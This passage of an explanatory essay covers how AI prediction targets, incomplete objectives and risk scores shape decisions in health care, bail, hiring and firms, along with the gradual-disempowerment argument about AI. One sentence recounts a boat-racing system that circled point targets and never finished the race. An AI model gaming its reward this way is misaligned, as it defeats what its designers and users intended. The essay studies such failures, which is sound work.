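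| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of selected patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models would have seemed good enough to a prospective buyer. Switching from the first target to the last reduces the costs that the selected group accounts for by about a quarter, increases its share of illness by about 40 percent, and nearly doubles its proportion of Black patients.

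The study's most quoted result is larger, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the proportion of Black patients among those who qualify automatically. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being forecast, which isn't available when a forecast is made, so the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

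Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the statistical method. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

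The study also led New York's Department of Financial Services to begin investigating Impact Pro, the product at issue, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union. By January 2025, American health systems had phased out several clinical tools that used race to predict outcomes, and STAT News' *As deadline looms, health systems rush to ensure clinical algorithms don't discriminate* (2025) reported that systems that received federal funding had until May to vet the rest for discrimination. It was unclear how they would do this. Checking whether a tool used race as an input would not have caught Impact Pro, which predicted costs without using race.

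Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such errors earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compares possible targets using a small sample, and tests it on the health cost problem with 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how a wrong target interacts with the choice of inputs. Adding an input can make a forecast of the target more accurate but less useful as a guide to what people care about. For example, patients who live next to a specialist clinic may run up higher bills without being any sicker, so software that uses their address will be better at predicting costs but worse at identifying who needs care.

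Illness is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programmes, which ought to go to the patients they would help most. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, but a patient with five conditions and an excellent doctor may gain less from extra nursing than one with three conditions and no regular doctor.

### What a judge may want besides court appearances

A prediction target can also be appropriate but incomplete. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. In simulations, using software to predict this risk could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people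 jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed appearances.

This comparison is unfair to a judge who also had other aims, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. Suppose a missed appearance does 100 units of harm and jailing someone does 20, so jail is the better choice when the risk of a missed appearance exceeds 20 percent. A judge who thinks that jailing a child's only carer does 40 units of harm will use a 40 percent threshold for such carers and release one whose risk is 30 percent. Anyone who scores decisions by missed appearances will count this release as a mistake that the software corrects, even though the software would have changed the objective.

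Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested other aims the judges might have had. The software did better than the judges on every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could still do so while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed. These results make the judges' decisions harder to defend, but such tests can cover only aims that are reflected in the data. For example, if court records don't show which defendants care for children, nobody can test whether the judges were trying to protect those children.

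### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that gaps like these are routine and largely unavoidable. It compares the objective that developers give an AI system with a contract between a principal and an agent. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every state, which means writing out all of u(x, θ). No real contract does this. Even one that looks complete, such as "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200", leaves out exceptions that both sides assume. The buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer doesn't have to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

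The table pairs some of their reasons for gaps in contracts with the equivalent for AI. The bank examples are hypothetical.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why AI objectives have gaps | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Developers overlook side effects | Nobody considers a customer stranded abroad without a card |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly | The bank uses one figure for every wrongful refusal |
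| A court could not verify the outcome | No known method can learn it | Embarrassment at the till leaves no record |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the objective | The bank reviews its figures each quarter |
| A court will settle disputes | A third party will fill the gap | A regulator rules on complaints |

The last two rows describe gaps that people leave on purpose because they expect to know more later. Whether this is wise depends on how much harm the system can do before then.

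People can use incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. A farmer who agrees to deliver peas knows that rotten ones don't count, even if the contract doesn't say so. Software that pursues only its stated objective doesn't take such unstated terms into account. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can supply the missing terms as people do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison between contracts and AI objectives to language models, for which a complete objective would need a score for every possible answer to every possible request.

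Even with unlimited drafting time, one gap would remain because people want different things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue. The hospital's patients, doctors and insurers could each have chosen a different target, but a software company chose one for them.

### From many judges to a few designers

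Agrawal and colleagues argue in *Power and Prediction* (2022) that machines have no power of their own, because a person decides in advance what a machine should do with each prediction. But that person may not be the one who used to decide. For example, when employees review payments one at a time, an employee who misjudges the harm of refusing a payment affects only the customers they handle. When software does the reviewing, whoever configures it makes that judgment once for all customers, so a mistake can affect any of them.

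Flint, Michigan, one of the book's examples, had to replace its lead water pipes without knowing which houses had them. Two academics built software to predict where the lead was, and most of the digs it guided found hazardous pipes. The city then hired a new contractor and dug across all its districts, partly because residents wanted to be sure about their own pipes. The share of digs that found hazardous pipes fell to about 15 percent, and a court settlement later required the city to use the predictions again. The dispute was about payoffs, because residents valued reassurance and the software's target gave it no weight. Lawyers and a judge settled it, rather than the engineers on the street.

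Goldfarb warned in the Justified Posteriors interview that when a firm buys its software, the vendor makes much of this judgment. The firm can take some of it back by adapting the product, but it then has to decide whether to forbid a few bad outputs or make every output fit its own values. Fradkin suggested that the firm could instead use whichever model it likes, write its own test of good output, and adjust the system until it does well on that test. A hospital that tested its care management software against illness would have noticed a problem that a test against cost could not reveal.

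Goldfarb described a manager at a large health-care organisation whose job five years ago was to build AI tools. Now 20 or more people a week come to him with products, and he picks one or two. He is useful because he knows which decisions his colleagues insist on keeping, which they would negotiate over, and who would be unhappy but unable to resist. He has a good deal of influence for someone who makes no medical decisions, but he can choose only among the targets that vendors have chosen to offer.

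### When headquarters learns what the café manager knows

Judgment can also move within a firm, from its branches to its head office. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who cannot pass it all on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how this argument changes if AI can collect that knowledge.

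The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. A manager can make a café more valuable by learning the neighbourhood's tastes, but no contract can specify how hard to try. Managers therefore put in as much effort as their expected share of the proceeds justifies, and that share depends on what they could earn if negotiations broke down. Owning the café increases that amount, because an owner would still have a business and a non-owner would have nothing.

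Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Imagine the three parties joining in random order, with each receiving, on average, what they add on arrival. A manager arrives last in one third of the orders and joins headquarters alone in one sixth. In the remaining half, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to produce alone. Let V be what a little extra effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and one café. Two numbers then matter:

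- The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which V increases when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of V that a manager who owns the café could obtain without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

The part of the manager's incentive that comes from arriving last is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is

λV/6 if headquarters owns them, and

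V/6 + αV/2 if the managers own them.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also invests more when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is more efficient whenever this condition holds. Central ownership may be more efficient even when the condition fails, if headquarters' investment matters enough.

All this assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If it can't, a café is worthless to headquarters without that café's manager, and owning both cafés brings no coordination gain when only one manager takes part. The table shows the part of the incentive that depends on ownership for V = 6, λ = 2 and α = 0.2.

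| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Only the managers have the local knowledge | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Software has made the knowledge transferable | 2.0 | 1.6 |

In the top row, local ownership is better however large the coordination gain, which is Hayek's conclusion. In the bottom row, central ownership is better if λ > 1 + 3α, and this holds because λ is 2 and 1 + 3α is 1.6. If α were 0.5, the managers would still keep their cafés, because the coordination gain would have to exceed 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which a shopkeeper used to know about better than any distant executive. Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales data.

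Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can handle only K of the chain's N cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, the coordination gain must exceed 2.41 if headquarters can handle half of them, but only 1.20 if it can handle all 100. AI that reads more information at once therefore favours central control, even if it reveals nothing new about any café. This version of the condition adds up incentives across managers, as if strong incentives in some cafés made up for weak ones in others. Since extra effort has diminishing returns, the required gain may be higher than the formula suggests when headquarters can't handle every café (K < N).

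In the model, a manager's effort is also equally valuable before and after software incorporates the manager's knowledge. In a real chain, the manager would have less to discover once the software contained information about what the neighbourhood liked. The firm would then have less reason to worry about the manager's incentives or to employ a manager with any discretion.

### Evidence of centralisation, and forces against it

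Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that a manager's job was to execute the plan, "not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff chose what each store would stock.

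Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures on market concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Across the private sector, the market share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

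The case studies support the model better than these figures do. A large chain can leave plenty of discretion to its branches, so growth in market share does not show that decisions have moved to the centre. Cheap imports or lax competition policy could also favour large firms. A more direct test would be whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise decisions, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as future research.

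They describe several forces that favour local control:

- Rare cases leave little data for software to learn from, and some knowledge comes from being in the room and reading a customer's face.
- Signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program may lose money if it waits a few milliseconds.
- Contracts between machines have gaps too, so a local AI system may need the right to act when something unforeseen happens.
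- Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can keep decisions dispersed, and people may simply prefer a human judge or therapist.

Codified knowledge can also spread outwards from headquarters. If software gives a café manager the purchasing expertise that only headquarters used to have, an independent café becomes easier to run. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where branches depend heavily on one another. They think the other exceptions will cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. This is more convincing for rare cases than for the law, which better technology does not change by itself. Their second force moves decisions away from headquarters but not back to people, since the local decision-maker on Mars is also a machine.

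### Losing influence without handing it over

Centralisation within firms could spread to politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large firms can lobby more effectively, that the same firms may control the AI systems people get their information from, and that people may invest less in education if it earns them less.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power, because machines would become more competitive than people in nearly every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Governments and firms have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As that need shrinks, they face less pressure to listen to people, even if nobody's legal rights change.

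An obvious reply is that people would still set the aims. In a LessWrong discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that AI systems designed to act as parts of a larger agent, rather than as agents in their own right, would address the problem fairly directly. Another agrees but notes that Kulveit and colleagues do not, and is unsure whether they doubt that everyone would get such a system or that having one would be enough.

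Kulveit and colleagues answer in part that organisations deploy most AI, and that organisations' aims match people's aims less well than they appear to. Competition can make this worse. Suppose half of an economy's output comes from firms whose owners insist on human decisions, and these firms grow by 2 percent a year. The other half comes from firms that let AI decide, and they grow by 5 percent. After 25 years, the firms with human decisions produce only about a third of the output, even though every owner has kept the right to set their firm's aims and none has changed their mind.

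Voters could tax or regulate the faster-growing firms at any point in those 25 years, so the argument assumes that they don't want to stop the erosion, don't notice it, or have already lost too much influence to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another assumption behind gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption needs defending, because an economy in serious disorder might struggle to keep paying for chips and power stations.

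## Evidence on people who decide with AI predictions

In the economic models, a prediction changes people's beliefs about the state but doesn't change their payoffs. Researchers can test this. Suppose a bank employee refuses any payment they think has more than a 10.7 percent chance of being fraudulent. If software raises their estimate for one payment from 5 to 20 percent, they should refuse it. But if they would have estimated 20 percent anyway, the software's prediction should make no difference to their decision.

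Comparing decisions with and without the software isn't enough, because a difference could have at least four causes.

| Possible cause | What changes | How a study can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | The person's estimate of the state | Ask for an estimate before and after the prediction |
| Deference | The person follows the software without working out an answer | Vary the software's quality, or see what happens when it is wrong |
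| Fear of blame | The personal cost of a bad outcome | Vary public scrutiny, or add a recommendation that contains no new information |
| Changed values | The weight the person gives to each outcome | Compare decisions made at the same estimate |

The last method can't separate changed values from fear of blame, since both make people act differently given the same estimate. Fear of blame fits the models if payoffs include personal consequences, as they did for the café manager who had to explain to head office why they had ignored a forecast. Changed values would conflict with the models, because the software would be altering payoffs that the models take as given.

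### Risk scores and the weight people give to risk

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to test whether seeing risk scores changes people's values. They ran it in May 2020 with 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About half considered whether a court should jail defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Some participants estimated the risk in each case, while others made the decision. A random half of each of these two groups saw a software-generated risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation.

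Nobody did both tasks, because asking for an estimate would have made people think about risk even without the software. So Green and Chen used the average estimate for each case to approximate what the decision-makers believed. The last two rows of the table follow from the equations they fitted to the decisions.

| | Defendants, no score | Defendants, score | Loans, no score | Loans, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
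| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Jailed or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Jailed or refused at an estimated risk of 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Estimated risk at which jail or refusal becomes more likely than not | 46% | 45% | 69% | 52% |

The score made participants' estimates of risk more accurate and lowered them by 14 percentage points on average, which should have helped loan applicants. In a simulation where participants weighed risk as they did without the score, refusals fell from 22.2 to 14.9 percent, but with the weighting they actually used, refusals rose from 22.2 to 23.2 percent.

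The bottom row shows this as a change in payoffs. Without the score, participants acted as if refusing a good applicant did about 2.2 times as much harm as a default, and with it, as if the two did nearly equal harm. Few applicants had estimated risks that high, so these ratios are extrapolations, but refusals also doubled at a risk of 30 percent.

For defendants, the threshold hardly moved. Participants who saw the score jailed more of the defendants above it and fewer of those below it, which Green and Chen interpret as greater sensitivity to risk. The same pattern could appear without any change in values if the score only made people's risk estimates for each defendant more similar. Suppose everyone jails a defendant whose risk they put at 50 percent or more, and estimates for the same defendant have a standard deviation of 20 points. A defendant with an average estimate of 60 percent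 goes to jail in 69 percent of decisions, and one with an average estimate of 40 percent in 31 percent. If the standard deviation falls to 10 points, those rates change to 84 and 16 percent.

Green and Chen say their data rule out greater confidence as an explanation, but they did not observe the estimates of the people who made the decisions. Closer agreement can't explain the loan result, because it would have reduced refusals of low-risk applicants. The result could instead have arisen because people who had to estimate the risk of default without guidance wrote down figures higher than the beliefs they would have acted on. The score would then have corrected the figures without affecting the decisions.

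Participants didn't notice any change in themselves. Those who saw the score were less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk. In the simulations, the new weighting lowered the share of defendants in jail but widened the gap between Black and White defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Professionals may respond similarly. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises a 2020 experiment in which risk information led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. Green and Chen point out that such a result can't show whether the judges raised their estimates of risk or gave risk more weight.

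In a randomised trial reported in 2019, M. Kate Bundorf, Maria Polyakova and Ming Tai-Seale studied how software affected older Americans' real purchases of prescription drug insurance. People who received an algorithm's expert recommendation were more likely to switch plans. The researchers' model of these choices suggests that the software changed both what people knew about the plans and how much they valued particular features. Separating these two effects depends on the model, because a high score could convince someone that a plan was good in ways they couldn't observe, and this new belief could look like a change in what they valued.

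### What doctors know and what they want

Ribers and Ullrich (2023), in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, estimated payoffs and skill separately for 175 Danish clinics, using data on 36,972 consultations for suspected urinary tract infections between 2010 and 2012. Antibiotics help only if the infection is bacterial, and unnecessary use breeds resistant bacteria. Doctors have to decide at once whether to prescribe them, but a laboratory result arrives about three days later, so the researchers could check every decision against the result.

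To see how this separates skill from payoffs, imagine three clinics that each have 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients.

| Clinic | Infected patients treated | Uninfected patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 45 |
| C | 75 | 30 |

Clinic B treats more of both groups than clinic A, as expected if its doctors have the same skill but worry less about resistance. Clinic C treats more infected patients but no more uninfected ones, so its doctors must be better at telling the two groups apart. Real clinics also have different mixes of patients, which Ribers and Ullrich estimated with machine learning.

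They found that the average doctor values the harm from one more prescription at 0.43 times the benefit of treating an infected patient immediately. This implies that the doctor prescribes when the probability of infection is above 43 percent. They then simulated two ways of using predictions based on patients' records.

| | All prescriptions | Prescriptions without a bacterial infection | Infected patients treated at once |
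|---|---|---|---|
| A rule replaces the doctors' discretion | −8.9% | −22.7% | No change |
| Doctors receive the predictions and decide | +3.5% | −3.9% | +8.3% |

Better information helps doctors pursue their own aims, which here means treating more infected patients. The rule reduces antibiotic use partly because its designers gave it a different aim. A health service that wanted fewer prescriptions and gave its doctors only predictions would be disappointed, even though the doctors decided better by their own standards.

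The second simulation assumes that doctors use the predictions perfectly and keep the same payoffs, so it relies on the framework's claim and does not test it. A later experiment with Danish doctors suggests that assuming perfect use is optimistic. For *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 primary care doctors in late 2025. The doctors estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe for six hypothetical patients, before and after seeing a test result. A random half of the doctors saw results from a dipstick, a common urine test, while the rest saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history.

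Each test came out positive for 80 percent of infected patients and 40 percent of uninfected ones. With either test, a doctor who starts at a 50 percent chance of infection should therefore move to 67 percent after a positive result and 25 percent after a negative one.

On average, the doctors changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 10.9 after an AI result. About a third largely ignored the AI, compared with 7 percent who ignored the dipstick. The doctors who largely ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but they did not prescribe noticeably better or worse than the others.

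Doctors erred most after negative AI results. Their responses imply that someone who started at 50 percent would move only to about 35 percent, instead of 25. Medical training teaches doctors that a negative dipstick result is more informative than a positive one, and they allowed for this when using the dipstick. But they treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative, although the AI had the same accuracy figures as the dipstick. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

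So prescriptions broadly followed beliefs, as the framework predicts, but the beliefs were wrong. This doesn't prove that the doctors' values stayed the same. The experiment also asked every doctor for a probability, which may have encouraged them to reason in a way they wouldn't in a busy clinic.

In a further test, the doctors received both results. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. Doctors who updated correctly would have changed their estimates by 7.3 points less in this case than when the results were independent, but the actual difference was close to zero. Huang and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2023 experiment on radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. Without contextual information about the patient, AI predictions did not make the radiologists' decisions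 more accurate on average, and intermediate risk scores could make decisions worse. Xu attributes the poor performance of people who work with software to differences in goals, but these two experiments suggest that people who share the software's goal may still do badly because they combine the information incorrectly.

### Recommendations that add no information

Until June 2011, judges in Kentucky received predictions of whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, but no recommendations based on them. A new policy then added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. If judges used the software only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

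*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) finds that decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The policy also made judges consider the predictions, which they had already been doing in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase to the recommendation itself for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without software.

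Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. The evidence fits this explanation, but judges might also have taken the policy as a statement of what the state wanted, which would change their objective, or followed the recommendation to save mental effort. The study's design rules out new information as the cause but can't distinguish among these explanations.

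Elections test the effect of blame more directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or committed crimes. A lasting change in values or better information would have persisted after election day.

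The same motive can therefore make judges more lenient in one place and more severe in another, depending on what the software recommends. It may be much weaker in other settings. None of the Danish doctors mentioned liability when they explained how they had used the AI. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to Danish law, which compensates injured patients without holding individual doctors responsible.

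### What happens when people override software

Judges often disagree with bail software. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges in a large American city make more accurate decisions when they override it. Their method separates a judge's skill from the judge's leniency. Suppose the software recommends releasing the 70 lowest-risk defendants out of 100, but a judge releases 80. A judge who was only more lenient would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores, so the researchers compare that group with the 80 the judge released. If more of the judge's group miss court or get arrested, the judge is worse than the software at predicting who will.

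The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release many people similar to those whom strict judges jail. The researchers used the outcomes for these released defendants to estimate what the jailed ones would have done.

Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The remaining 10 percent, about six of the 62 judges in the study, did better than the software.

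The two groups of judges used the information in the software in much the same way, but differed in how they used information it lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

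The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so their overrides test whether people can improve a prediction with private information, not whether they know what outcomes are worth. A judge with other aims could look unskilled in this comparison, as in the New York bail study. Angelova and colleagues checked for such aims by repeating the analysis for different groups of defendants and got similar results.

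Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in a 2018 study that hiring managers who overruled a job test more often ended up with worse hires, measured mainly by how long people stayed in the job. Some managers may have cared about qualities that don't affect how long people stay, but a manager with useful private information about retention should have outperformed the test on that measure.

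Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI in criminal courts, including work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on a sentencing tool in Virginia. When judges there departed from the tool's advice, defendants' age, employment and marital status were associated with leniency, but Black defendants received longer sentences. Leniency based on age could reflect a considered view about punishment, but it is hard to find a legitimate aim that would justify the racial difference. Following the tool consistently would probably have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending, so whether the overrides made sentencing worse depends partly on how one weighs those outcomes.

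The review also covers the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a real court. Judges with the tool followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, but made about as many errors as judges without it. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and its main outcomes occurred in about 30 percent of them. If half the cases were in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 4 percentage points. A few judges may also have improved while others got worse, leaving the average unchanged.

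Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. An earlier analysis combining 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Cases where people improved on the software

Like the best six or so bail judges, staff at a child-maltreatment hotline disagreed with software in useful ways. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied how these staff decided which calls to investigate. The staff's decisions moved closer to the software's assessments after it was introduced. But a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow those. The software didn't warn them which scores were wrong, so they can't have been following the scores blindly.

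In a separate comparison using data from the randomised court trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations alone produced more errors than the judges made without the tool. In particular, the tool would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. Replacing these judges with the tool would have made the court's decisions worse, even though giving the tool to the judges made little difference.

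Experts also depart from simple rules for good reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients. Their greater knowledge may explain this, although the study doesn't show that their health improved as a result.

In all these cases, the person may know something that the software or the rule leaves out. The more likely the software is to be right, the stronger that evidence must be to justify overruling it. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad and the software's answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. A person should overrule it only if their own evidence is at least 2.3 times as likely when the software is wrong as when it is right. If the chance is 95 percent, the evidence must be at least 19 times as likely. People should therefore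 overrule more accurate software less often, so a judge who was right to overrule an old tool often might be wrong to continue at the same rate after switching to a better one.

### Better software and less effort

People can add evidence to an AI's prediction only if they look for it themselves. In Athey and colleagues' model, a better AI gives a manager less reason to look. The management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea in an experiment reported in a 2022 paper. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations, and varied the quality of the AI.

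Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on each CV and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it more effectively. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences, so professional experience did not prevent people from relying too much on the AI.

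This is evidence of deference, because better information alone would have made the recruiters more accurate. It also supports the result that a firm can be worse off after improving its AI if a person still makes the final decision. But the experiment tested only a few levels of AI quality, and a recruiter who always accepts the advice of a nearly perfect AI will also be nearly perfect.

Courts show much less sign of this problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. Unlike the recruiters, judges have made similar decisions for years without software and must answer publicly for the results. The tools are also weaker. Given one defendant who goes on to misbehave and one who doesn't, six widely studied bail tools would give the first a higher risk score between 64 and 73 percent of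 the time, so someone who used such a tool for a while would have many chances to see it fail.

### Do the older results still hold?

Most of this evidence concerns software that is simple by the standards of 2026. Many risk tools add up points for a few facts, such as age and previous convictions. The Kentucky policy dates from 2011, the Danish prescribing records end in 2012, and Green and Chen ran their experiment in 2020. The effect sizes may not carry over to a language model that can explain its advice, answer objections and revise a recommendation in seconds.

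The 2026 experiment with Danish doctors confirms older findings that experts give AI too little weight and count the same information twice when it reaches them by two routes. The tool was hypothetical and gave only a positive or negative result, so the experiment doesn't show how doctors treat advice from a current language model. The doctors' familiarity with generative AI did not predict whether they used the tool's results.

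An experiment with GPT-4o by He and colleagues points to a different error. Participants expected the model to share their tastes, and so would have delegated too many decisions to it. The two findings are compatible, because people's expertise and their beliefs about the software differ between settings. A doctor may distrust an unfamiliar diagnostic tool and still let a chatbot choose a restaurant. Neither experiment overturns the bail results, because neither measured whether professionals' overrides led to better outcomes.

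### Forecasts of a person's own choice

AI can also predict the decision itself. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how people respond to such predictions with a version of Newcomb's paradox. A participant may take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has already predicted that the participant would take only box B, and otherwise it is empty. The participant doesn't know the prediction, and their choice can't change what is in the box.

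Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only box B. Yet in the first study, 41 percent of participants took only box B when an AI's prediction had supposedly determined its contents, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had. In a larger study, 42 to 45 percent took only box B with the AI and 15 percent with a random process. Exchanging messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beforehand made no difference. The AI in these studies didn't predict anything, so participants were responding only to the belief that it had.

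This doesn't fit neatly into the economists' framework, because in the decision problem from the first section, the probability of each state doesn't depend on the person's action. Participants who took only box B seem to have reasoned that doing so made the box more likely to be full. Their payoffs had not changed, since $4 is still better than $3, and the AI had given them no information about what was in the box.

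Naito and Shirado argue that such reasoning can be rational for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, such a person expects 3q dollars from taking only box B and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from taking both, so taking only box B is better if q is above two-thirds. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average, which would make box B alone worth $1.86 and both boxes worth $2.14. Those who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took two did. Some individuals may have been confident enough in the AI to justify taking one box, but average beliefs don't explain the choice.

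Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In hypothetical situations such as a job interview, 27 percent of choices followed the one-box pattern when an AI had made the prediction, 37 percent when a human expert had, and 11 percent when nobody had. The important factor seems to be the belief that someone or something knows what one will do.

The effect also persisted after repeated failures. In the last study, participants played five rounds and learned the result after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so box B was always empty. In the fifth round, 31 percent of this group still took only box B, about twice the share who did so under the random process in the earlier study.

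Across both halves of this study, the AI's accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent, although it never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of the rise was probably ordinary learning, since anyone who finds box B empty several times has reason to take box A as well. Either way, a company that looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that its software had become better at predicting its customers, when the customers had changed their behavior.
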